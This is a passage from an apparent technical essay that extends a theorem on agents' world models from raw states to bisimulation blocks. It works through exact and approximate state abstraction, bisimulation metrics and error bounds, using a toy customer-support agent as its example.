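The trouble with exact bisimulation is how easily it breaks.

*Derivation.* Suppose that a fix resolves diagnosed French tickets with probability 0.7 instead of 0.8. The first round then separates the two diagnosed states from each other as well as from the new ones. The second round separates the two new states, because asking a question leads from them to different blocks. The procedure ends with six blocks for six states, so grouping does not reduce the number of states. A change from 0.8 to 0.799 would have had the same effect.

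Bisimulation metrics, which measure how far two states are from being bisimilar, exist largely for this reason. Cipollone and colleagues object more broadly that bisimulation and related definitions mainly capture cases where one can drop features of the state or exploit a symmetry. The toy example is such a case, because language is a feature one can drop.

### What the goals can mention

Bernardo and Miculan define bisimulation without labels. In the systems they study, the initial distinctions between states come from which actions are possible in them. The support agent can take every action in every state, so without labels partition refinement would start with all states in one block and stop immediately, distinguishing none of them.

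With too few labels the problem is less obvious.

*Derivation.* Suppose goals can mention only whether a ticket is open or closed. Resolved and escalated tickets are both followed by a new ticket with certainty, so only their labels distinguished the two states, and they now merge. This gives a valid bisimulation with three blocks. A fix closes a new ticket with probability 0.4 and a diagnosed one with probability 1. An agent could excel at every goal in this vocabulary and model all three blocks accurately without knowing which tickets it had resolved.

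Additional labels can also split blocks they don't describe. If goals could mention the language of a resolved ticket, "resolved" would need an English and a French version. Refinement would then also split new and diagnosed tickets by language, because a fix can take each ticket only to the resolved state in its own language. There would be seven blocks, even though no goal mentions the language of a new ticket. If the labels were rich enough to identify every transcript, φ could not merge any of them.

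The theorem must therefore specify the labels, and we can conclude only that the agent has a model of its environment as far as those labels and their consequences go. This seems acceptable, because an agent has no reason to track differences that never affect its goals. But whoever chooses the labels can make the theorem as easy or as hard to satisfy as they like, so they should choose the labels before looking at the agent.

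### Goals over many steps

Bisimulation compares states one step at a time, whereas goals can stretch over hundreds of steps. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2011), in *Bisimulations Meet PCTL Equivalences for Probabilistic Automata*, connect the two through a logic called PCTL*. Its formulas include statements such as "whatever the policy, the probability of ψ is at most q", where ψ describes a sequence of states using "next" and "until" (which includes "eventually" as a special case). Bisimilar states satisfy the same formulas. Since this holds for every q, the best chance of achieving ψ is the same from any two bisimilar states.

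An agent starting from one of two bisimilar states can copy whatever would work from the other. It records the blocks visited and the actions taken so far, and chooses each action with the probability that an agent starting from the other state would choose it after the same record. Both agents then produce each sequence of blocks with the same probability. This argument does not depend on the number of raw states.

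Song and colleagues leave actions out of their logic, but the goals in the theorem of Richens and colleagues can include them. *(Derivation.)* Adding the agent's last action to each state's label covers those goals. States that were bisimilar before remain so if they have the same last action, because bisimulation compares their transitions separately for each action.

### Coarser groupings

An agent with a single task can often ignore more than bisimulation allows. Li, Walsh and Littman set out a taxonomy of such groupings in 2006, which Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise. The strictest grouping preserves the one-step model, and bisimulation is their example of it. A coarser one merges states if each action has the same value in both, assuming that the agent acts optimally afterwards. The coarsest merges states whenever the same action is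 optimal. (The other two types preserve the values of actions under every policy, or the optimal action together with its value.)

Groupings can differ greatly in size. In a grid world that Walsh and colleagues describe, each state consists of a position, a colour and a counter, and the colour and the counter can each take d values, so the number of raw states grows as d². A grouping that preserves the optimal action values can drop the counter, so its size grows in proportion to d. It has to keep the colour because the penalty for changing the colour depends on the current one. But changing the colour is never optimal, so a grouping that preserves only the optimal action and its value can drop the colour too, and its size doesn't depend on d. A grouping that preserves only the optimal action keeps just the horizontal coordinate, and planning over its blocks gives a policy that is suboptimal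 in the real grid. All the other types in the taxonomy are safe for planning.

Equal values are poor evidence that states behave alike, which is a problem for using these groupings to make a theorem independent of the number of states. In the toy example, the best chance of resolving the current ticket without escalating it is 0.8 from both a diagnosed ticket and a new one, because the agent can keep asking about the new one until it knows the cause. Those two states differ in their best action, but some states have the same value for every action and still lead to different states.

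*Derivation.* Suppose a diagnosed ticket can be one of three kinds, and the only goal is to resolve it without escalating it. After a question, a ticket of any kind stays as it is with probability 0.9, and the customer demands an escalation with probability 0.1.

| Diagnosed problem | After "fix" | Best chance if it asks now | Best chance if it fixes now |
|---|---|---|---|
| forgotten password | resolved 0.8; escalated 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.8 |
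| broken part, replacement not ordered | replacement ordered 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.8 |
| broken part, replacement ordered | resolved 0.8; escalated 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.8 |

A grouping based on optimal action values puts all three states into one block. This loses nothing for this goal, because the agent should try a fix in each state. But a fix leads directly to "resolved" with probability 0.8 from two of the states and 0 from the third, so the abstract kernel's probability for this transition could be any number from 0 to 0.8, depending on how one weights the states.

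### Why a general agent needs the full condition

The three kinds of ticket look the same only because there is one goal. For the goal "try a fix now and have the ticket resolved at the next step", the best chance of success is 0.8 for the forgotten password and 0 for the part that nobody has ordered. An agent that has to handle goals like this one can't treat those two tickets as equivalent.

The goal "take action a now and be in block z′ at the next step" is an ordinary goal of depth two, because Richens and colleagues define a sub-goal's target as a set of state-action pairs. The first target is action a in any state, and the second is any action in any state in z′. An agent that doesn't take a fails. If it takes a from raw state s, it succeeds with probability P(z′ | s, a) whatever it does later, so the best possible chance of success equals this transition probability.

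Suppose merged states must have the same best chance of success on every goal of this kind. Then, for each action, they have the same probability of moving to each block. If φ also keeps states with different labels apart, it is a bisimulation. The result of Song and colleagues then implies that merged states have the same best chance of success on every longer goal about blocks.

For the toy agent, with two actions and four blocks, there are only eight of these goals. A grouping that preserves the best chance of success on all eight also preserves it on goals of depth 1,000. The coarser groupings in the taxonomy are adequate for an agent with one task, but not for an agent whose tasks include these eight.

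The derivation assumes that goals can refer to the blocks. With only the labels "open", "resolved" and "escalated", no goal can refer directly to a diagnosed ticket. Labels alone can still distinguish such states, but only through nested statements. Larsen and Skou proved that two states are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas in a logic built around statements of the form "after action a, φ holds with probability at least p" (here φ is a formula, not the abstraction map). In the version of the toy example where fixes work less well in French, a new English ticket satisfies the formula "after a question, with probability at least 0.6, a fix would resolve the ticket with probability at least 0.8", but a new French ticket does not. The inner statement corresponds to the first round of refinement and the outer one to the second. Treating each block as a label is simpler, and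 the support agent example does this by letting goals mention all four abstract states.

The goals must also be able to refer to actions. Song and colleagues give an example of two states from which an agent can reach three final outcomes. The agent has the first two options below in one state and all three in the other.

| Option | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
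| second | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| extra | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

For any goal defined only by a set of outcomes, at least one of the other two options is at least as good as the extra one. The best chance of achieving any such goal is therefore the same from both states, although they are not bisimilar. A goal that refers to the extra option distinguishes them.

Rewards can also sometimes reveal the extra option. *(Derivation.)* If outcome 1 is worth three points, outcome 2 nothing and outcome 3 two points, the first two options are worth 1.7 points each and the extra one 1.8. In *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues (2022) train agents with a form of bisimulation that takes the goal into account. They prove that the resulting representation is sufficient for any later task whose reward depends only on the state. Those tasks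 include more than yes-or-no goals about outcomes, but they still can't reveal every difference. If the extra option were an even mixture of the first two, no reward for outcomes could reveal that it existed.

Two-step goals determine what a grouping has to preserve, but they can't be used to extract a model from an agent. When the goal prescribes the first action, a competent agent takes it whether the chance of success is 0.1 or 0.8. Goals that leave the action open but concern only the next step don't help either, as Richens and colleagues showed for myopic agents. Extracting a model still requires asking the agent to bet on the number of successes in many tries, although each try may now start from a different transcript in the same block.

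## Restating the theorem when merged states behave identically

If the blocks form a bisimulation, it makes no difference which transcript in a block a try starts from. The theorem of Richens and colleagues then carries over from states to blocks with the same error bound. This result does not seem to have been published. The closest published result is a theorem by Khetarpal and colleagues in which the outcome of an action can be any set of states, such as all arrangements of a table with the red cube in a certain place. But their proof still estimates the probability of moving from one particular state to another.

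### The theorem over blocks

*Derivation.* Let φ send the raw states of a controlled Markov process to K blocks that form a bisimulation. There may be infinitely many raw states. Write P = P(z′ | z, a) for the probability that action a leads from block z to block z′, which is the same from every raw state in z. Suppose that there are at least two actions, that some sequence of actions can lead from any block to any other, and that the agent's policy is deterministic. If the agent has a failure rate of at most δ on every goal of depth up to n that mentions only blocks and actions, its choices determine an estimate P̂ of every such P, with

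|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof has four steps.

The original theorem already allows goals about blocks, because the target of a sub-goal is a set of state-action pairs. For the support agent, the target of "eventually try a fix on a diagnosed ticket" is the set of all transcripts whose current ticket is diagnosed, each paired with the action "fix". This is one sub-goal however many transcripts there are. If targets had to be single states, the goal would need a separate chain for each transcript, joined by "or", and Cifuentes allows only finitely many chains in a goal.

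The blocks also form a controlled Markov process, because a bisimulation meets Kemeny and Snell's criterion for every action. Knowing the whole raw history does not improve the prediction of the next block, given the current block and the action.

The third step shows that seeing the raw state gives the agent no better chance at a block goal. For example, an agent might ask questions about English tickets and try fixes on French ones. Someone who sees only the tickets' statuses and the agent's actions would see it start with a question on 70% of new tickets and a fix on the other 30%, then repeat that action while the ticket stays new. A second agent that can't tell the languages apart could do the same by tossing a weighted coin for each new ticket and remembering the result. Both agents produce every sequence of blocks and actions with the same probability, so they achieve every block goal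 equally often.

The same method works for any policy if the second agent averages the first agent's choice probabilities over the raw histories that fit the record of blocks and actions so far. The best chance of achieving a block goal is therefore the same whether or not the agent sees the raw state, and it can be calculated from the K blocks alone. Rosas explains that the name "bisimulation" refers to this kind of imitation.

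Finally, the diagnostic goal works for blocks as it did for states. A try now means taking action a in any raw state in z, and it succeeds if the next raw state is in z′. Every try succeeds with probability P, whatever happened before, so the number of successes in N tries is binomial. The agent must also be able to get back to z. In the original proof, its routes back to a state form a tree rooted at that state, and a tree of K blocks works equally well. The rest of the original proof uses only the binomial distribution, so it applies unchanged.

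Richens and colleagues prove their lemma about binomial probabilities only for transitions between two different states, but blocks often lead back to themselves (for example, a fix leaves a new ticket unchanged with probability 0.6). The lemma still holds for these transitions because each use of the action in the block starts a new trial wherever the last one ended, and Cifuentes states the lemma for any pair of states.

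The other problem is that a deterministic policy can look random to someone who sees only blocks, as the policy that depends on the customer's language does. We therefore can't apply the original theorem directly to the block process. But the proof needs only the first action to be deterministic, and it is as long as we ask the agent every question from the same starting transcript. A different starting transcript might give a different estimate, but that estimate would satisfy the same bound.

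### What the theorem still requires

| | Original theorem | Theorem over blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Size | finitely many raw states | finitely many blocks, any number of raw states |
| Return | every raw state reachable from every other | every block reachable from every other |
| Transition probabilities | constant over time | constant over time and equal within each block |
| Actions | at least two | at least two |
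| Competence | all goals of depth up to n | all goals about blocks of depth up to n |

Raw states no longer have to recur. In the support example, one way to collect tries at fixing diagnosed tickets is to try a fix, wait for the next ticket and ask questions until it is diagnosed. This takes fewer than four steps per try on average, so 50 tries take about 180 steps, even though no transcript repeats.

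The theorem applies only if the blocks recur, and some natural blocks, such as those of the complaints agent, don't. Nobody can take back an order number once it has been given in a conversation, so the agent can't return to the block it started in. A queue of customers would solve the problem, and a reset might too. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav use resets to get repeated tries in partially observed environments. They also find that accepting situations close enough to the earlier one, rather than requiring an exact match, adds a small, bounded error and greatly reduces the number of samples needed.

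With infinitely many blocks, reachability would not be enough to guarantee a return.

*Derivation.* A walk on the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on moves up one position with probability 0.6 and down one with probability 0.4, whatever the agent does, except that it always moves up from 0. Every position can be reached from every other, but a walker at position 1 has only a 2/3 chance of ever returning to 0, so it is very unlikely to complete many tries there. Grouping the positions into even and odd blocks gives a bisimulation, and the walk returns to each block every second step.

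The most demanding condition is that probabilities be exactly equal within each block. It also rules out many changes over time. If customers grew less patient as the day went on, long transcripts would behave differently from short ones with the same status, so they could not share a block. Research on language agents treats this condition as an ideal. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) describes an agent whose abstract states depend on facts it learns as it acts. Learning more facts is supposed to bring the grouping closer to a bisimulation, and the theory allows for small remaining differences.

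Competence is easier to come by than before, though still a lot to ask.

*Derivation.* Four blocks and two actions give 2⁸ = 256 possible targets. With three time operators ("now", "next" and "eventually"), there are about 590,000 chains of depth two, compared with more than 10⁶⁰ in the environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The number of goals that join such chains by "or" is still astronomical, but with 50 tries per transition the proof uses only 4 × 2 × 4 × 51 = 1,632 diagnostic goals. This number doesn't depend on how many transcripts there are. It grows with the number of actions, though, and an agent that can send any message has an enormous number of actions.

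### How much depth the blocks save

*Derivation.* For an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 on block goals of depth up to 101, the theorem gives these bounds in the support example:

| Transition | Probability | Error at most |
|---|---|---|
| new to diagnosed, after a question | 0.6 | 0.073 |
| new to escalated, after a fix | 0.3 | 0.068 |
| diagnosed to resolved, after a fix | 0.8 | 0.060 |
| new to resolved, after a fix | 0.1 | 0.045 |
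| resolved to new, after either action | 1 | 0 |

A transition with probability 0.7 would have the same bound as one with probability 0.3, about 0.068. These bounds are the same whether a block contains two raw states or infinitely many.

Since absolute errors say little about rare transitions, it is fairer to compare the two theorems by relative error. *(Derivation.)* For the bound to be at most a tenth of P, the depth must satisfy

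n − 1 ≥ 200(1 − P) / (P(1 − δ)).

Suppose an action leads to a million equally likely next states, and φ sorts them into ten blocks of 100,000 each. With δ = 0.1, the original theorem needs a depth of about 220 million (111 million tries) to estimate the probability of a single next state to within 10%. The theorem over blocks needs a depth of about 2,000 (1,000 tries) to do the same for a block.

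### Why adding up raw probabilities does not work

One could try to get the block probabilities from the original theorem at the smaller depth by estimating each next state's probability and adding up the 100,000 estimates for the states in a block. The individual estimates would be poor, but their errors might cancel.

*Derivation.* With 1,000 tries, a perfect agent chooses "at most k" at every threshold, as in the earlier example with 100 next states, so every estimate is zero. Their sum is therefore also zero, although the block's true probability is 0.1. The theorem permits this because, with δ = 0.1, its error bounds for the 100,000 entries add up to 3.3, which is too large to constrain a probability.

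More tries help less than one would expect. The estimates stay at zero until about 693,000 tries, when the chance of never seeing a given next state falls below one half. Then they all jump to 1/693,000 at once, and their sum goes from zero to 0.144. These errors come from rounding a median to a whole number and all have the same sign, so they don't cancel as random sampling errors would tend to.

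No other way of combining the answers would help either. *(Derivation.)* Take a second environment in which the block's probability is 0.2, so that each of its 100,000 states has probability two in a million. With 1,000 tries, a perfect agent still chooses "at most k" every time. Its answers about single next states are the same in both environments, so no one can tell from them whether the block's probability is 0.1 or 0.2. A question about the block itself does distinguish the two environments. At a threshold of 150 successes in 1,000 tries, the agent should choose "at most" in the first and "more than" in the second.

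The original theorem's assumption already covers such questions, so any agent that satisfies it must encode the block probabilities, even where the theorem's conclusion about single states is almost uninformative.

### Agents that randomise or fail at some goals

The extensions of the original theorem also carry over, since they depend only on binomial probabilities. *(Derivation.)* With P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and 50 tries, Cifuentes's bound over blocks limits the error to 0.113 for an agent that randomises, compared with 0.068 for a deterministic agent.

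Using blocks instead of raw states matters most for Nayebi's version, where an agent that knows nothing can have an average failure rate below 2/|S| over the raw states.

*Derivation.* With four blocks, the average entry of the transition table is 0.25, so guessing zero everywhere gives an average error of 0.25. An agent that always chooses "at most k" is wrong at about a quarter of the thresholds when there are many tries, and most of those mistakes are serious, so its average failure rate is also close to 0.25. If an agent instead has an average failure rate of 0.02 over 1,000 tries, and Nayebi's γ is set to ¼, the average error of its table is at most about 0.085, well below the 0.25 from guessing zero. With 1,000 raw states the bound would be the same, but guessing zero would have an average error of only 0.001.

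Khetarpal and colleagues allow something in between. Their agent must come close to the best possible performance on each goal with high probability, but it may occasionally fail by any amount. This condition would also carry over to blocks, but the proof assumes that failures at different thresholds are independent, which is hard to believe. *(Derivation.)* An otherwise perfect agent that mistakes a probability of 0.7 for 0.8 chooses the wrong half at every threshold from 35 to 39 in 50 tries. These five mistakes are not independent, because the same false belief causes them all.

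### What the agent need not know

The theorem doesn't cover what happens inside a block. In the support example, 70% of new tickets are in English. *(Derivation.)* If that changed to 30%, the table over blocks would stay the same, and so would the best chance of achieving every block goal. An agent that ignores the language would do exactly as well as before. We therefore can't infer from its answers to questions about blocks which language the next customer is likely to use, let alone what the customer will write.

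The theorem also does not show that the agent sorts transcripts into these blocks internally. Richens and colleagues note the same limitation in the original result, which proves that the policy encodes a world model but not that the agent uses one to plan.

Merging states also doesn't make immediate goals any more informative. *(Derivation.)* Suppose somebody already knows that a question leaves a diagnosed ticket unchanged with probability 0.9 and escalates it with probability 0.1. They want to learn r, the probability that a fix resolves the ticket rather than escalating it. They can choose any set of blocks and ask the agent to be in one of them at the next step. To reach "resolved", the agent should try a fix, and to stay in "diagnosed" it should ask a question. If either block will do, a question is better as long as r is below 0.9. For every possible set, the best action stays the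 same while r is between 0 and 0.9, so an agent that is perfect at these goals makes the same choices whether fixes work 80% of the time or 8%.

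## When merged states behave only roughly alike

In practice, almost every useful grouping merges raw states whose transition probabilities differ slightly. The theorem over blocks doesn't cover such groupings, so a usable version has to allow small differences.

### The spread within a block

Suppose each diagnosed ticket is either a software problem, which a fix resolves with probability 0.8, or a hardware problem, which a fix resolves with probability 0.6. If the fix fails, the customer demands an escalation. The agent can tell the two kinds apart, but goals can depend only on a ticket's status, so φ puts both kinds in the block "diagnosed". The central value for the probability of resolution is 0.7, halfway between the lowest and highest probabilities in the block, and each kind differs from it by 0.1. The within-block spread η is the largest such difference over all blocks, actions and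 next blocks, and it is zero in a bisimulation.

One can keep the whole interval from 0.6 to 0.8 instead of choosing one number for the block. Givan, Leach and Dean (1997), in *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, introduced models that give an upper and a lower bound for every transition probability and reward. Such a model represents all exact processes that fit within the bounds, and they proposed using it, among other things, to describe variation among merged states. A policy then has an interval of values rather than a single value. Wu and Koutsoukos (2008) extended the method to reachability, that is, whether the process gets to certain states at all, which is closer to the goals of the necessity theorems.

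*Approximate Abstractions of Markov Chains with Interval Decision Processes* (2018) groups only states with the same label and uses intervals for their transition probabilities. It represents each group by "virtual" states, whose transition probabilities need not match those of any real state. The original model can also have infinitely many states. Badings (2025) shows that one can solve some control problems with continuous states and actions by analysing only a finite model with sets of transition probabilities.

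### What the diagnostic goal returns

*Derivation.* Let P̄ be the central value for the transition from block z to block z′ under action a. Suppose the agent can get to z with certainty from any raw state, its policy is deterministic, and its failure rate is at most δ on every goal of depth up to n about blocks and actions. The estimate P̂ = k*/N from its switching point then satisfies

|P̂ − P̄| ≤ η + √( 1 / (2(n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

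To prove this, let p_lo and p_hi be the lowest and highest probabilities of this transition among the raw states in z. Whatever happened before, each try succeeds with a probability between these two. The best chance of "at most k" successes is therefore no higher than if every try succeeded with probability p_lo, and no lower than if every try succeeded with probability p_hi. For "more than k" successes, p_lo gives the lower limit and p_hi the upper.

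As in the original proof, the agent's choice of "at most k" at the switching point k* means a binomial count with success probability p_lo is at most k* with probability at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). By Chebyshev's inequality, k* therefore can't be far below N p_lo. Similarly, the agent's choice of "more than" at k* − 1 means k* can't be far above N p_hi. Dividing k* by N gives an estimate between p_lo and p_hi, apart from the usual error that shrinks as n grows.

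The spread does not shrink with n or with δ. Rosas proves a similar bound for planning, in which the error in the estimated values consists of a learning error and an abstraction error that remains however well the agent has solved the abstract problem. Rosas suggests refining the abstraction once the learning error falls below the abstraction error. *(Derivation.)* In the ticket example with δ = 0.1, the two terms of the bound are equal at a depth of about 57, or 28 tries. At a depth of 5,000 the bound is still 0.11, so beyond the first few dozen tries, splitting the block is better than asking deeper questions.

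### Why there is no single right answer

The remaining η comes from the agent's freedom to choose which ticket to try, not from a looser proof technique. The sub-goal "eventually try a fix on a diagnosed ticket" doesn't specify a ticket, so the agent can skip one by asking questions until the customer demands an escalation, which takes about ten questions on average, and then wait for a better ticket. An agent pursuing "at most k" successes will try its fixes on hardware problems, and one pursuing "more than k" will try them on software problems.

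*Derivation.* With 100 tries, the best chances for an agent that can choose its tickets are:

| k | Chance of at most k, hardware only | Chance of more than k, software only | Choices open to an agent with δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 0.870 | 1.000 | "more than" |
| 66 | 0.909 | 0.999 | either |
| 70 | 0.985 | 0.989 | either |
| 71 | 0.992 | 0.980 | either |
| 74 | 0.999 | 0.913 | either |
| 75 | 0.999 | 0.869 | "at most" |

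A perfect agent switches at 71. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 may choose either half for every k from 66 to 74, because it is very likely to succeed with either. If all tickets had a success probability of 0.7, an agent with the same failure rate would have to switch at exactly 70.

Other agents in the same blocks give different answers. An agent at a company with only software problems can still return to every block, but it never meets a hardware ticket, and if it is perfect it switches at 80. At a company with only hardware problems, a perfect agent switches at 60. Each answer is correct for the agent that gives it, and the theorem's bound has to cover them all.

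The imperfect agent has more freedom when there are more tries. *(Derivation.)* With 1,000 tries and δ = 0.1, an agent that can choose its tickets may choose either option for every k from about 620 to 783. As the number of tries grows, this range, as a fraction of the tries, expands to fill the interval from 0.6 to 0.8. The perfect agent's switching point approaches about 0.707 times the number of tries, which isn't the success rate of either kind of ticket or of an even mixture.

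The blocks also stop forming a Markov process, as they did in the example where questions worked less well in French. *(Derivation.)* Someone who sees only the blocks doesn't know which of the two companies the agent works for, so each successful fix should raise their estimate that the next one will succeed, and no fixed entry in the table can be correct.

Very rare tickets can matter as much as common ones. Suppose one diagnosed ticket in 10,000 is a duplicate that a fix always resolves. The interval then runs from 0.6 to 1, and η doubles. An agent seeking many successes can wait for duplicates because "eventually" has no time limit, though finding 100 would take about a million tickets.

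### Goals that leave less choice

One remedy is to use goals that don't let the agent choose which ticket to fix. *(Derivation.)* Each try could consist of three sub-goals: eventually have a diagnosed ticket, try a fix on it now, and be in "resolved" at the next step (or, for a failure, in some other block). The agent must then try a fix on the first diagnosed ticket it gets. If the two kinds of ticket are equally common, arrive in random order, and can be told apart only once diagnosed, each try succeeds with probability 0.7. The floor disappears, and 100 tries take a depth of 301 instead of 201.

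But 0.7 now depends on the mix of tickets as well as on the fixes. If the agent could recognise hardware problems earlier, it could get rid of them before diagnosing them, and the mix would then depend on its behavior. Weighting raw states by how often the agent visits them has the same problem.

Another remedy is to estimate the two ends of the interval separately. *(Derivation.)* Let the agent choose between resolving a ticket with a single fix and getting more than k successes in 100 fixes. Both goals reward success, so the agent will use software tickets for both, and its switching point depends only on p_hi. A perfect agent switches at k = 77, which gives an estimate of 0.77 for the true 0.8. With 10,000 fixes the estimate is 0.797. For the corresponding goals about failures, the switching point depends only on p_lo, and 100 fixes give an estimate of 0.59 for the true 0.6.

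With δ = 0.1, the switching point for successes lies between 75 and 78 instead of anywhere from 66 to 75. (This works if p_hi is below 1 − δ. For higher probabilities, several successes in a row can replace the single fix.) An agent that is competent at all block goals is also competent at these goals, so a restated theorem can recover an interval where it can't recover a single number. The interval will still be 0.2 wide because the tickets differ by that much.

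### Bisimulation metrics

The spread η measures differences over one step. Two raw states with the same one-step probabilities to each block could still lead to different futures if the next raw states differ within their blocks. A bisimulation metric accounts for this. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2004) defines the distance between two states as the maximum over actions of a weighted sum of the difference in immediate reward and the distance between the distributions of next states.

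With labels in place of rewards and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the distance becomes

d(s, t) = 1 if s and t have different labels, and otherwise
d(s, t) = γ × the largest value over actions a of W( P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a) ).

W is the Kantorovich distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, where moving from state u to state v covers a distance d(u, v). Since d appears on both sides of the definition, the solution is a fixed point. Starting with a distance of zero everywhere and applying the formula m times approximates it with an error of at most γ^m. Ferns and colleagues prove that their distance is zero exactly for bisimilar states, and *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2005) extends the construction beyond finite environments.

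*Derivation.* Take the earlier six-state example with γ = 0.9, where a fix resolves diagnosed English tickets with probability 0.8 and French ones with probability 0.7. After a fix, one has to move 0.1 of probability between "resolved" and "escalated", which have different labels, so the distance between the two diagnosed states is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A question takes the two new states to the two diagnosed ones with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves them where they are, so their distance satisfies

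d = 0.9 × (0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4d),

which gives d ≈ 0.076. Exact bisimulation separates all six states, but the metric shows that the English and French versions are close.

Ferns and colleagues also consider a metric that is faster to compute, which uses total variation over the bisimulation classes. This metric treats next states that differ at all as completely different. In the example, it would put the two new states at a distance of 0.9, nearly the maximum, because a question never takes them to the same class. In a test on a 5 × 5 grid, it went abruptly from merging nothing to merging everything as the tolerance increased. The Kantorovich version was more gradual at high discount factors, but took 100 to 10,000 times longer to compute.

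For rewards, Ferns and colleagues prove that two states' optimal values differ by at most the distance between the states divided by the weight on rewards. If each block groups states within ε of a chosen central state, and the weight on rewards is 1 − γ, a block's value differs from that of any state in it by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9, this bound is 200ε, where values go up to 10.

*Derivation.* Suppose achieving a goal after t steps counts for γ^t instead of 1. Under the version with labels, the best expected scores from two states at distance d then differ by at most d on any goal about labels and actions. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. If the labels differ, the scores differ by at most 1. If the labels agree, an agent has made the same progress towards the goal from either state, and the remaining difference is at most γ times the expected distance between the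 next states under the best pairing.

The metric also bounds the spread η. If goals can mention every block and any two raw states in the same block are within distance d of each other, then η is at most d/(2γ). For the diagnosed tickets in the example, this bound is 0.05, which equals the actual spread because 0.7 and 0.8 are each 0.05 from their midpoint.

### What discounting hides

The goals that Richens and colleagues use have no discount, so success after a million steps counts as much as success now. A discounted metric can therefore badly understate how much two states differ on such goals.

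*Derivation.* Suppose the customer reopens one closed ticket with probability 0.001 at each step and never reopens another. Until then the tickets look the same. With γ = 0.9 their distance satisfies

d = 0.9 × (0.999d + 0.001),

so d ≈ 0.009. But the chance that the customer ever reopens the ticket is 1 for one ticket and 0 for the other. A discount factor of 0.9 gives little weight to anything beyond the next few dozen steps, and in that time the difference rarely shows. With γ = 0.9999 the distance would be 0.91.

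*Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) studies the undiscounted distance for processes without a choice of actions. The distance between two states is the probability that two copies of the process, one started in each state, ever have different labels at the same time, when their random outcomes are coordinated to make that probability as small as possible. For a pair like the closed tickets, the distance is 1 if there is any leak and 0 if there is none. An arbitrarily small error in an estimated probability can therefore raise the distance between perfectly matched states from 0 to its maximum of 1.

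The example breaks an assumption of the original theorem, because the process can never leave the second ticket. If there are finitely many states and all of them can reach each other, the agent can eventually get to any label with certainty, and only the waiting times differ *(derivation)*. If the customer reopens the second ticket with probability 0.00001 per step, the average waits are 1,000 and 100,000 steps, but both tickets are eventually reopened with probability 1. A goal of depth 1,000, which requires the ticket to stay closed for the next 1,000 steps, still distinguishes them, with chances of 0.37 and 0.99. At a depth of ten the chances are 0.990 and 0.9999, and an agent could treat the two tickets as the same with hardly any loss.

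Small differences can also build up when every state recurs. In another example by Fatmi and colleagues, one person tosses a fair coin forever and another tosses a coin slightly biased towards tails. Each gains a point for tails and loses one for heads. The fair coin's score goes up and down without limit, while the biased coin's score goes to infinity. The undiscounted distance between the two is 1 however small the bias. This is less of a concern for goals of limited depth, because detecting a bias of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses.

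In *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026) prove that bisimilar states stay close under small changes in the probabilities exactly when runs from the two states can be coordinated so that they end up in the same state with probability 1. A polynomial-time algorithm checks this condition. In the six-state example where language makes no difference, the English and French versions of a ticket meet it, because both lead to the single state "resolved" or to the single state "escalated".

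*Derivation.* Two different transcripts can never pass this test, because each keeps its own past and so they never become identical. The theorem covers only finite processes, but the concern behind it applies to transcripts too. If customers who began in French are slightly less patient, and the transcript preserves that fact, the difference can affect every later ticket. Someone who estimates probabilities from a limited number of conversations can't rule this out for all time, but can bound its effect over a given number of steps.

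### The cost of acting on merged states

Most published guarantees for approximate grouping concern performance: how much does an agent lose if it plans with the merged states and then acts in the real environment? Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, bound this loss for four kinds of grouping, with rewards between 0 and 1. If merged states have optimal action values within ε of each other, the loss is at most

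2ε / (1 − γ)².

If instead their rewards are within ε, and so are their probabilities of moving to each block, the stated bound is

2ε(1 + γ(|S| − 1)) / (1 − γ)³,

where |S| is the number of raw states. The second kind of grouping is the one that matters here, since similar values don't imply similar transitions, and its bound contains the very number that abstraction was supposed to remove. With γ = 0.95, 100 raw states and ε = 0.001, it allows a loss of about 1,500, although no policy can be worth more than 20.

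The bound doesn't need to depend on the raw state count. The proof adds up a difference of at most ε for each of the K blocks, then replaces K with the larger |S|. The same step assumes that all raw states in a block have the same value, which may be false. Comparing each raw state with the abstract model avoids both problems, because a value in the abstract model depends only on the block.

*Derivation.* Let D be the largest total variation distance between a raw state's probabilities of moving to each block and the corresponding row of the abstract table. Suppose rewards differ from the abstract ones by at most ε, and let Δ be the largest difference between a real and an abstract action value. The rewards contribute at most ε to Δ. Using the wrong row contributes at most γD/(1 − γ), since no two abstract values differ by more than 1/(1 − γ). The differences at the next step contribute at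 most γΔ. Solving for Δ gives

Δ ≤ ( ε + γD/(1 − γ) ) / (1 − γ).

An agent that always takes the action with the highest abstract value loses at most 2Δ/(1 − γ), and therefore at most

2ε/(1 − γ)² + 2γD/(1 − γ)³.

This bound does not depend on the number of states. With D = ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.95, the bound is 16. That is a poor guarantee on a scale that ends at 20, but it stays the same for a billion raw states. If we know only that each entry is within η of the abstract table, D can be as large as Kη/2, so the bound depends on the number of blocks, K. Measuring the error of the whole row at once avoids this dependence.

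Mustakim and Lehnert prove a related result for infinitely many states. They compare the value of a fixed policy in two models, measuring errors over whole distributions and weighting each state by how often the policy visits it. Large errors in rarely visited states therefore matter little. However, the weights depend on the policy, which is risky for a general agent because a new goal can lead it to seek out a state it rarely visited before, as the duplicate tickets show.

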